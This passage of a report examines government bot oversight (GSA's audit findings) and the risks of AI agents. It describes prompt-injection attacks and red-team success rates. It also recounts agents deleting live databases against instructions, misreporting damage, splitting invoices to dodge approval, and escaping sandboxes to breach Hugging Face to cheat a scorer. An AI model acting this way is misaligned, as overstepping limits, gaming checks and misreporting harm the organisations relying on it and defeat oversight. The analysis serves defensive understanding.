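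The 8 per cent also understates how much the 20 points can affect a worker's level, because every level below Critical lies within the first 90 points and Moderate is only 20 points wide. A worker whose data, networks, output and account add up to 25, as the invoice bot's do, is Low if it is supervised and does not act on its own insights. If it runs unattended and unreviewed, it scores 45 and is Moderate. When those four factors add up to between 36 and 55, the extra 20 points always move the worker from Moderate to High.

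Even so, the weighting produces some strange rankings. An attended assistant that looks up names in a staff address list, using a standard account on the internal network, scores 75, which is High. An unattended agent that decides for itself which of the agency's operational records are out of date and deletes them can score 45, which is Moderate. GSA allows a standard account to include the right to delete, so the agent gets this score if the records contain no personal information and are neither critical nor very numerous. Deleted records, unlike a leaked address, can be recovered from a backup, but only if somebody notices the deletions in time, and nobody is watching this agent.

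The bigger weakness is that GSA adds the factors together. Acting without review adds 10 points whether the worker is sorting meeting notes or treating patients, though a wrong decision does far more harm in the hospital. In GSA's own materials, the hospital software scores 170 when it only recommends a treatment. It would score 180 if it gave the treatment without waiting for a doctor. Both scores are Critical, so the hospital would need the same kind of sponsor, the same authenticator and the same six-monthly signatures for either version.

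Those controls would not do much about a wrong treatment anyway. A stronger key makes it more certain that an order came from the hospital's software and not an impostor, but the order could still be wrong. GSA's code reviews and monitoring are more relevant, as is its requirement that staff be able to halt the software, but they may not do so until after the patient has had the drug.

GSA lets agencies adjust the levels to suit their own risk tolerance, and an agency could go further and give more points for autonomy. That would help with the agent that deletes records, but not with the hospital's software, which is already at the top level. The hospital would need a separate rule that a doctor must approve each treatment before the software gives it.

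## Did one large bot programme follow its own rules?

GSA broke several of its own rules for bots, and deleted or softened some of them while auditors were checking whether it complied. GSA's Office of Inspector General (GSA OIG), which is independent of the agency's management, conducted the audit and published the findings in August 2024. GSA's record matters to other agencies because it set up the Federal RPA Community of Practice, which advises more than 1,400 members in over 100 departments and agencies.

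### What the auditors examined

The audit ran from October 2022 to March 2024. In December 2022 GSA had 119 active bots and 24 retired ones. The auditors interviewed officials and compared the programme's practice with the March 2020 edition of GSA's guide to bot security, which was in force when the audit began.

The auditors checked who still had access to each of the 24 retired bots. They also chose 20 active bots, by judgement rather than at random, and read the system security plan for each of the 16 systems those bots used.

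GSA OIG sampled 16 of the 21 GSA systems that bots used, and it warns that the results can't be projected to the other five. But the sample covers about three-quarters of the systems, so the overall result would change little even if the other five had perfect plans. The findings on monitoring don't depend on the sample, because they concern work that the programme did not do for any bot.

### Three checks that GSA did not carry out

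The 2020 guide required three kinds of check once a bot was in use. The first, baseline monitoring, was supposed to alert managers if a bot read, wrote or moved more data than GSA had authorised. GSA never developed the ability to do this.

The second rule required each bot's custodian to review its activity log every week for errors in its logic or processing. Managers told the auditors that custodians had never received access to the logs. Any custodian who tried to do the review would have discovered this immediately, yet the rule had been in the guide for two and a half years when the audit began.

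The third was an annual review of each bot's security controls and activities, after which GSA would decide whether the bot could keep using GSA systems. The programme did not complete these reviews either, so bots stayed in use without the yearly decision the guide required.

Programme staff said that many of the guide's requirements were unrealistic and should never have been in it. That may have been true of the weekly reviews, since reading the logs of 119 bots every week would mean 6,188 reviews a year. It is less convincing for the annual reviews, which would have averaged two or three a week across the whole agency.

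### Security plans that left out the bots

GSA also required each system's owner to list, in the system security plan, the bots that used the system and the data that moved between the bots and the system. Where relevant, the owner also had to explain whether a bot signed in as itself or as its custodian, how its privileges differed from the custodian's, and when staff changed its passwords or keys.

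None of the 16 plans met this requirement. Seven didn't mention bots. Ten failed to list and authorise the non-person entity (NPE) accounts under which GSA runs its bots.

The first of those figures may slightly overstate the failures, because the 2020 guide exempted simple bots from plan updates and GSA OIG doesn't separate simple bots from complex ones. However, a different GSA policy, on access control, required the plans to cover NPE accounts, and most of them failed to do that too.

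These gaps can mislead the people who rely on the plans. If the ledger's plan omits the invoice bot, ap-entry-01, the assessors may never ask how it signs in, and the authorising official may accept the ledger's risk without knowing that software enters invoices every morning.

The bot programme and the system owners each had a reason to leave updating the plans to the other, because system staff write the plans but the programme knows which bots use which systems. The guide made the programme's managers responsible for ensuring that the plans were updated. The programme's security staff told the auditors that this was beyond the programme's responsibilities, resources and authority, but the security manager and GSA's chief information security officer later agreed that the programme should track the updates.

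### Access that outlived the bots

When GSA retires a bot, its custodians and developers no longer need access to it or to the data and systems it used. GSA had assigned 56 custodians to the 24 retired bots and failed to remove access within 14 days for 55 of them. Two custodians kept access for more than four months to a bot that had handled social security numbers. Seven kept access to a similar bot for almost ten months. Eight of the 55 still had access when the auditors asked, and GSA then removed it promptly.

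The programme's director said the 13 developers of the retired bots had never lost their access. The systems involved held personal, financial and procurement-sensitive information. The director explained that nobody had considered how to retire bots when GSA set up the programme.

GSA objected to the 14-day test because its policy only requires staff to notify account managers within 14 days that an account is no longer needed. That is a fair reading of the rule, and it makes the figure of 55 less damning. But it does not explain the delays of four and ten months, or why the developers kept their access indefinitely.

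GSA also said that it disabled retired bots promptly, which reduced the risk. Disabling ap-entry-01 would stop anyone from running it, but its developer might still be able to open the ledger under their own name. GSA could not always show when it had removed a person's access. Managers had requested the removals through informal channels, and for three custodians they had no document confirming the removal.

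### Changing the rules during the audit

In February 2023, four months after the audit began, GSA published a new edition of the guide that no longer included baseline monitoring, weekly log reviews or annual reviews. The chief information security officer approved it. GSA also changed the required updates to security plans into "suggested actions". The programme's security manager told the auditors that system staff should make these updates at their own discretion and only if necessary.

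Deleting a rule that nobody follows can make sense. An official who reads that custodians check the logs every week may approve a riskier bot because of it, unaware that no such check exists. GSA told the auditors that its changes kept bots secure at the start and over time. FedScoop's *GSA risks exposing systems and data due to weaknesses with RPA program* quotes a letter in which GSA also argued that it had revised its security rules deliberately as the programme grew, because no federal guidance existed.

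GSA removed the checks without first working out what should replace them. GSA OIG found that the agency made its changes in reaction to the auditors' questions and had not assessed whether they suited the programme or protected its data. If reading every log by hand was too much work, GSA could have had software look for unusual activity and send only those cases to a custodian. GSA wrote its first rules itself and could have tested whether staff could follow them, though the lack of federal guidance might explain why those rules were poor.

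### Could a bot delete thousands of records?

GSA and the auditors disagreed most sharply over a risk that the auditors had described as background. The auditors wrote that a bot could wrongly delete or overwrite thousands of records before GSA noticed. GSA replied that its controls made such deletion "technically impossible", and that no bot could delete or overwrite data "unless specifically programmed to do so".

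That second assurance doesn't cover a bot that correctly follows a faulty script. Suppose a developer programs a bot to delete duplicate invoices but has it compare only the supplier and the amount. If a supplier charges £4,200 every month, the bot will delete all but one of its invoices. GSA's other controls might stop the bot early enough, but GSA OIG doesn't report testing them. The auditors replied that they had taken the risk from a 2020 guide by the Federal RPA Community of Practice, which warns that one automation can process tens of thousands of transactions in a batch. They added that the passage was not an audit finding.

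GSA also said in its letter, as quoted by FedScoop, that it had avoided any security incident related to its bots. The audit describes missing checks and excess access, but reports no case in which a bot damaged data or someone misused leftover access. Still, GSA had neither baseline monitoring nor weekly log reviews, so it had fewer ways to detect an incident. It might not have noticed, for example, a bot copying one supplier's details into another supplier's record.

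### What became of the seven recommendations

GSA agreed with all seven of the auditors' recommendations, but not entirely with their finding. It also promised to restore the requirement that security plans cover bots. GSA's *Administrator's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2024) listed all seven recommendations as awaiting the inspector general's feedback at the end of September 2024. A year later, GSA's 2025 report to Congress no longer listed three of them as open, and GSA had moved the due date for the other four from July 2025 to 31 August 2026.

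The table gives the position on 31 March 2026, from GSA's *Administrator's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026).

| Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Assess the whole bot policy, including whether its monitoring works | Open |
| 2. Enforce the policy and ensure that its controls work | Open |
| 3. Require security plans to cover bots before approving them | No longer listed |
| 4. Check the plans of all systems that bots use, and update them where needed | Open |
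| 5. Ensure that system owners consider updating the relevant controls | No longer listed |
| 6. Check whether the controls in existing plans need updating | Open |
| 7. Remove custodians' and developers' access when a bot retires, and record it | No longer listed |

GSA OIG's public list showed the same four as open in April 2026. GSA's next report to Congress, covering the six months to September 2026, should show whether the agency met the August date.

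The three recommendations that GSA appears to have settled mostly called for new requirements and procedures. To satisfy the third, GSA would have had to restore the rule it had softened, so the February 2023 guide may no longer describe its full requirements. The four that remained open would require staff to check whether the monitoring works, enforce the rules, and review the plans of existing systems. More than a year and a half after the audit, GSA had made more progress on setting requirements than on showing that they were followed.

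GSA has finished corrective work on another problem with the same programme. In 2023 its inspector general found no adequate evidence for GSA's claim that bots were freeing more than 240,000 working hours a year, and recommended that the agency evaluate its bots' performance and track their costs. In June 2026, two and a half years after the original audit, GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) concluded from documents and limited testing that GSA had taken the appropriate action.

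### The same gaps at other agencies

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had a much smaller programme with some of the same weaknesses. It had completed an ATO for its central bot platform, but HUD OIG's *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023) found that the department lacked important controls for securing the platform and auditing what bots did.

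HUD didn't have an accurate count of its bots either. In March 2022 it reported 14 in use, but its inspector general found only seven. Offices had abandoned two without using them, three were finished but not yet in use, and HUD had counted two separately although they ran as part of another bot's process. An agency that doesn't know which bots are running will struggle to review which systems they can access. The inspector general also found that HUD's staff could not properly maintain the bots if they broke, and HUD had stopped funding its main contractor in March 2022.

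HUD OIG recommended that the department monitor bots' activity through central logs and regularly remove people who no longer needed access to the platform. Auditors at two agencies had now found the same two gaps. HUD OIG also recommended that attended bots use the credentials and rights of the person watching them. That brings back the problem of Ruth's borrowed login, but it stops employees from using a bot to exceed their own rights. A fourth recommendation covered planning and staffing. All four were still open in December 2025, almost three years after the evaluation.

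An earlier audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) offers weaker support, because it dealt mostly with costs and savings. *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that the IRS had no effective governance structure for its automation projects and no suitable method for developing them. By then, the IRS had been using its first bot for more than a year. It agreed to fix both problems.

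### Why predictable bots can hide weak supervision

The checks that failed at GSA all relied on a person to carry them out after the bot was already working, and the bot would run just as well if nobody did. By contrast, a ledger that blocks payments from ap-entry-01 will do so whether or not anyone has read the guide. GSA could have enforced some of its written rules automatically too. For instance, if each developer's access had expired after a year unless a manager renewed it, the 13 developers would have lost theirs even though nobody had planned for the bots' retirement.

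Poor supervision is also less dangerous when bots follow scripts, because an unmonitored bot will mostly repeat the steps a reviewer approved as long as the script, data and systems stay much the same. This may be partly why GSA could neglect its monitoring for years without a known incident, though the audit can't establish that. When software chooses its own steps, reviewers can't approve a fixed list of them in advance, so protection has to depend more on monitoring the software in use, which GSA had not managed to do even for scripted bots.

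## What changes when the software chooses its own actions?

The table compares a scripted bot such as ap-entry-01 with an agent told to "clear this week's invoices".

| | Scripted bot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the steps | A developer, before the first run | The model, during each run |
| What reviewers can check beforehand | Every step, screen and system | The instructions, tools, permissions, model version and results of trial runs |
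| What a passed test proves | The script handles that kind of input while the systems stay the same | The agent handled that input on that occasion; repeated runs give a success rate |
| How it fails | It stops, or repeats one mistake on every matching record | It makes different mistakes on different records, follows text that an outsider planted, or takes a route nobody approved |
| What a model update changes | Nothing, if the bot uses no model | Possibly any choice, even if the code and permissions stay the same |
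| Whether it can start further agents | Only if the script includes that step | Some agents can, during a run |
| What a log must hold to explain an action | The bot's identity, the action, the time, the input and the script version | All of that for each tool call, plus the instructions, what the model had read, the model version and the records of any agents it started |

### Where bot approval breaks down

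An agent chooses its steps as it works, so nobody can write a keystroke-level process document for them in advance. The accounts office could describe the result it wants, list the agent's tools and set some limits. The reviewer would then be approving a range of possible behaviour, and would have to imagine the bad cases. GSA's reviewers can delete a bot's permission if no step in its workflow uses it, but with an agent they would have no workflow to check the permissions against.

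Booth and colleagues' question of February 2026 about least privilege is hard to answer when an agent needs a system only occasionally. Suppose an invoice agent needs the contract store in ten weeks of the year. Permanent access is unnecessary for the other 42 weeks, but without any access the agent's work stops ten times. Booth and colleagues also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined. One supplier's price may be harmless, but a list of every supplier's prices would help a rival bidder, and an approver who looks at each system separately could miss that risk.

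Tests also prove less about software that chooses its own actions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance written in 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, says that the same prompt can lead to different actions. Models choose partly at random, and the material they process varies. The guidance adds that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

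If an agent processes 300 test invoices without an error, the office can be about 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below 1 per cent, provided that real invoices resemble the test ones. At sixty invoices a day, that rate could still mean up to about three errors in a five-day week. The estimate does not apply to unusual invoices that someone sends deliberately.

GSA's rule about changes also has a gap. A team must resubmit a bot after a change that affects its approved security, but a new model can alter an agent's behaviour while its accounts, permissions and connections stay the same. VentureBeat reported on tests by the AI laboratory Anthropic in which attackers planted instructions in web pages. Without extra safeguards, 5.9 per cent of attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's July 2026 results, the figure for the later Mythos 5 was 29.7 per cent.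 The figure for a third model, Claude Opus 4.8, was 31.5 per cent both times, which suggests that the test had not become harder. An office that upgraded from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 could have made its agent about five times easier to hijack without filling in an access form.

### What carries over

An agent still needs a named owner, an inventory entry, its own identity, and an approval and credentials that both expire. These controls don't depend on knowing in advance what the software will do. An official can be accountable for an agent without predicting each action, and a key can expire on schedule regardless of what the agent has done.

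The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic keys and appear in a registry, which staff regularly compare with the agents actually running. Systems should refuse any agent missing from the registry. Such a registry would have helped the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which miscounted its bots. Keeping the registry accurate is harder when an agent starts sub-agents to handle parts of a task, because a sub-agent may exist for only a few minutes and its operators may never see it. If the invoice agent started a sub-agent for each supplier and they all used its credential, the ledger would record their work under one name, as it does for bots that share an account.

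How much these controls and the agent's permissions help depends on why the agent does something unwanted. It may make a mistake, follow an outsider's instructions, or pursue its assigned goal in a way nobody approved.

### Honest errors

Suppose the agent checks the £4,200 invoice against the contract store and finds an agreed price of £3,900. It puts the invoice on hold and writes to the supplier about the difference. But the contract it found expired last year, and £4,200 is correct.

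The ledger would accept every request in this sequence. It can check whether the agent may put an invoice on hold, but not whether the agent has read the right contract. Permissions do limit the damage, since an agent that can't pay suppliers can't overpay them. If the ledger refuses a mistaken request, the agent often won't pursue it further, because it has no incentive to make that particular mistake.

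Separation of duties also helps, but only if the approver looks at the original documents. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that models can make up plausible information when they lack facts, often with no sign of this in the output. An approver who reads only the agent's summary could approve made-up information.

### The confused deputy

Another weakness of access control is that someone who lacks a permission can induce a program that has it to use it for them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) illustrates this with what he calls a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

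Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so staff gave it permission to write there. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler had authority from Tymshare to write the statistics and from the customer to write the debugging output, but it could not tell the operating system which authority it was using. Hardy considered having the compiler check file names but found no check that worked. Blocking only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, while blocking the whole directory would stop people who had a right to use it. Tymshare then let programs specify whose authority they were using, but some programs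 soon needed more than two sources of authority.

Hardy's answer was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer who had no capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article from the security software company Semgrep, also recommends capabilities for agents.

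Hardy's compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a developer could attach the right capability to each. But in an agent, one model reads both the accounts office's instructions and the supplier's invoice as text. If it mistakes part of the invoice for an instruction, it may use the office's authority to carry out the supplier's request.

### Prompt injection

Attackers can exploit that confusion through prompt injection, which means placing text in what a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. For example, a PDF sent to the invoice agent could include a line in tiny print at the bottom telling it to replace the supplier's bank details before payment. The sender has no account on the ledger, but if the agent is allowed to edit supplier records, its request arrives with a valid credential, and the ledger makes the change and records it under the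 agent's name.

The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar hypothetical case, in which an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then exploits the agent's excessive permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection. In another scenario, the attacker is an insider who acts openly. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks an agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because it has permission to do so.

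Permissions limit the damage from an attack as they do from an error, but an attack is likely to do more damage within those limits. An error could involve any action the agent is allowed to take, whereas an attacker will look for the most profitable one. An attacker can also try again after a refusal, and sending another invoice takes almost no effort.

### How often do these attacks succeed?

Vulnerability to prompt injection depends heavily on the model. The security company Gray Swan tests for it in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests launched in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was compromised within 15 attacks 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which organisations can download and run themselves. Gray Swan (2026)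 says that it funds its public tests itself and controls the findings, though it also does private evaluations for AI laboratories and developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia.

Anthropic described a similar Gray Swan test in its safety report for Claude Opus 5. People devised attacks for 28 scenarios, with aims such as stealing private data or causing an unintended payment, and the testers kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across models. A single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2 per cent of cases, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0 per cent. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1 and 20.0 per cent. If each attempt against Sol had an independent 3.1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38 per cent of the time. The measured figure of 20.0 per cent is lower, which suggests that some scenarios are much easier to attack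 than others.

Those attacks were fixed in advance, and a model can resist known attacks but fail against new ones. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models had already saturated the commonly used tests, so the scores no longer revealed much. Anthropic therefore also ran tests with attackers who refine their methods. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded without extra safeguards, followed by the number of scenarios that attackers broke at least once. The models used extended reasoning. Attackers had 200 attempts at each scenario in the coding and computer-use tests and ten in the browser test.

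| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%; 7 of 40 | 2.25%; 4 of 14 | 0.93%; 9 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%; 8 of 40 | 0.82%; 4 of 14 | 29.7%; 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 |

The averages can hide a serious weakness. In the computer-use test, in which the model operates a graphical screen, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54 per cent), all in a single scenario where roughly one attempt in 13 worked. An accounts office runs much the same task every day, so it needs to know whether its own task is the weak one.

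With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 test scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes this as a possible solution but adds that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real tasks, this result would be compatible with a weakness in up to about 2.3 per cent of tasks. However, Anthropic gave its attackers more help than most real ones get, since they could practise on the test scenarios and try many times without risk of being caught.

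The largest public evidence comes from a competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI laboratories and government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it. In one scenario, a spoofed marketing email made an assistant mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

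Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, including attempts that participants made while experimenting. Participants submitted about 68,000 attacks for judging, and roughly 13 per cent succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. However, the count of successes excludes harmful actions that the agent revealed in its reply, which could still cost an organisation money.

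*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that participants found at least one successful attack against every model, and that attacks which beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. CAISI's own agent-hijacking tests of January 2025 are too old to reveal much about the models organisations now use.

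### Unsanctioned means to an approved goal

An agent can also do something unwanted without an error or an attacker. Suppose the ledger blocks the invoice agent from approving the £4,200 invoice, but invoices under £500 need no approval. The agent could cancel the original and enter nine smaller invoices that add up to the same amount. It would still be pursuing the goal the office gave it, and the ledger would permit each entry.

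Refusing access often ends an honest error, but an agent pursuing a goal may look for another route. It could use any leftover permission or a password in an old email. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts.

Gray Swan's tracker measures a broader kind of cheating, called reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Rates of reward hacking ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because these rates also count tampering with the scoring system, an accounts office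 can't tell from them how often an agent would get round its ledger's controls.

The rate appears to be much lower in everyday use, at least for one model. Anthropic monitored its internal use and found Opus 5 or its earlier versions trying to get round safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses it checked. A large organisation could still see many such attempts, and monitoring may miss some. In one case, the model reasoned that a prohibition in its instructions didn't apply, used the prohibited command and did not tell the user. Withholding a permission is therefore a stronger control than instructing the model not to use it.

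### Do agents really need different controls?

Scripted bots can also do great damage. A bot with a faulty rule for identifying duplicates would keep deleting genuine invoices, whereas an agent might notice the mistake and stop.

Some products sold as agents run a mostly fixed workflow. A script might open the mailbox, have a model extract the supplier, amount and due date, and then enter them in the ledger. Reviewers could document every step and treat the extraction as the only uncertain one. An instruction planted in an email could still change the amount, but it couldn't make the software open the contract store or email a supplier. Approval should therefore depend on which choices the model controls, whatever the product is called.

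A broader objection is that ordinary identity controls are enough. The Australian Signals Directorate lends this some support by saying that organisations should manage AI within their existing security frameworks. Booth and colleagues also propose building on existing identity standards. The failure in the procurement scenario began with excessive permissions that nobody reviewed after deployment, which would be a mistake with a scripted bot too. But in the same guidance, the Directorate says that controls designed for people don't always work for agents, and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

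The objection is strongest when the organisation can withhold the dangerous permission. An agent that can't edit bank details in the ledger can't be tricked into doing so. But if the accounts office wants the agent to make genuine changes, it has to grant the same permission that a fraudulent change would use. Checking the agent's identity and permissions can't distinguish the two, so someone would have to verify the change itself, for instance by phoning the supplier on a number already on file.

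## What has gone wrong when agents could reach real systems?

Agents have deleted data they had permission to delete and broken into systems they had no permission to enter. Most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from journalists, the companies that ran the agents, or the organisations whose systems the agents entered. Their accounts sometimes conflict, so it helps to ask the same questions about each incident: what access the agent had, who granted it, which limit failed, who noticed, and how long it took to stop the agent.

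### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web application with an agent from Replit, whose online service writes software from plain-language requests. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin discovered the deletion on the ninth day of the project.

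*Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a Spanish university's blog, reproduces a press article saying that the agent could reach the data because Lemkin had built the whole application on Replit and used its database. The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent still had permission to change the database. @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, a Japanese article on agent failures, reports that Lemkin told the agent eleven times not to make changes. The agent still concluded that recreating the tables was the cleanest fix, and more than 1,200 records disappeared.

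Lemkin found the deletion himself, after it was complete. The agent then told him nobody could undo it, and he seems to have believed this. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's guide describes a rollback that also reverses database changes, and Replit did recover the data. Staff handling an incident should therefore check the agent's account of the damage against the backups and the documentation.

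### Amazon's disputed outage

In December 2025, engineers let a coding agent called Kiro make changes to a service at AWS, Amazon's cloud division. Kiro chose to delete the environment and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, a summary of a Financial Times report. Kiro had a human operator's permissions, and no second person had to review the change. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that there had been at least two such outages, which were "small but entirely foreseeable".

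Amazon blames "user error" and says a misconfigured role (a set of permissions assigned to an engineer) caused the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that the role gave the engineer broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users change that setting. Amazon says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. It calls the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

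Both accounts describe permissions that were too broad, and Amazon's reply does not address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. The broad role made the deletion possible, but the outage also required a poor choice by the model. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage by hand. But the task, according to @IT, was to fix a minor bug, and few engineers would delete a live environment for that.

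Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. A coding agent often works with its user's permissions, so a colleague could approve an engineer's access without anyone reviewing what the engineer's agent later does with it.

### Deletions in 2026

In April 2026, an agent at a company called PocketOS deleted the live database and its backups within seconds, despite safety instructions, according to РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes what appears to be the same case. It reports that the agent, which ran on a Claude model, hit an obstacle and responded by deleting a storage volume, which took nine seconds.

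The kind of emergency stop GSA wants would do little to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds, because an operator would first have to notice and understand the problem. The company could have denied the agent permission to delete, or kept its backups where the agent's credential did not work.

Backups largely determined how much data was lost in two later incidents. In November 2026 the law professor William Baude asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, Claude had left a message saying it had accidentally deleted his final syllabus and a year of notes. He recovered the files from Dropbox.

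A finished season of a reality show vanished from the Swedish production company Mastiff's server a few weeks before broadcast. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* says that the premiere has moved from 22 November to some time in 2027 because editors must recut the season from raw footage. The evidence that an agent was responsible is weak. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that Mastiff had recently given an agent access to the server and that the agent deleted the files, but the broadcaster, TV4, blamed human factors and a failed backup. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private.

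The security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. According to РИАМО, the researchers reviewed 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 344 that concerned companies. They recorded actual damage in 137 cases, 65 of which involved deleted data. The agent almost always had access to a command line or a code repository, and did not ask anyone to confirm dangerous commands.

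Cyera estimates that requiring a human to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 incidents. It sells products for controlling agents, so it benefits if companies think the problem is large. Dramatic failures are also more likely to be reported publicly, and nobody knows how many agent runs ended without incident over the same period, so the count can't be used to calculate a failure rate. However, Cyera's description of the typical case matches the Replit and Amazon cases.

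### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no open route to the internet. To let them install software, OpenAI gave them a shared credential for an internal package store called Artifactory, which could reach the internet.

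The trouble began with access that OpenAI had granted. In May, agents used the shared credential to leave files in Artifactory as messages for other agents, which required no security flaw. By 26 May, some had also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, which was forbidden. At about that time, an OpenAI team saw both the messages and the internet access.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a security test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to communicate, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic made Artifactory fail, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the flaws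 they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day the agents had rebuilt their message board and regained access to the internet.

They then found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they used such credentials, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 production servers and download four private code repositories.

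Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. They were mostly trying to cheat on the test. Within four hours, agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they thought the automatic scorer might reject an answer obtained by cheating. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked.

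The effort was pointless even for that purpose. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's version of the scorer did not make the check that the agents were trying to defeat. It also reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning and then returned to the goal.

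An accounts office could accidentally give its agent a task that cannot be completed properly, such as clearing every invoice when one cites a purchase order that does not exist. The agent would need a permitted way to report the problem and stop.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a detection system that uses language models to sort security alerts connected the signals. Hugging Face closed the flaws the attackers had used to get in, replaced the stolen credentials, and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data.

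OpenAI's own monitoring flagged unusual activity with Artifactory's credentials on 19 July. That same day, agents in a separate test had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind, and responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, made the connection and began to contain the agents. By 23 July, it had shut down all work with the main model's family, except for one version that it overlooked until 29 July.

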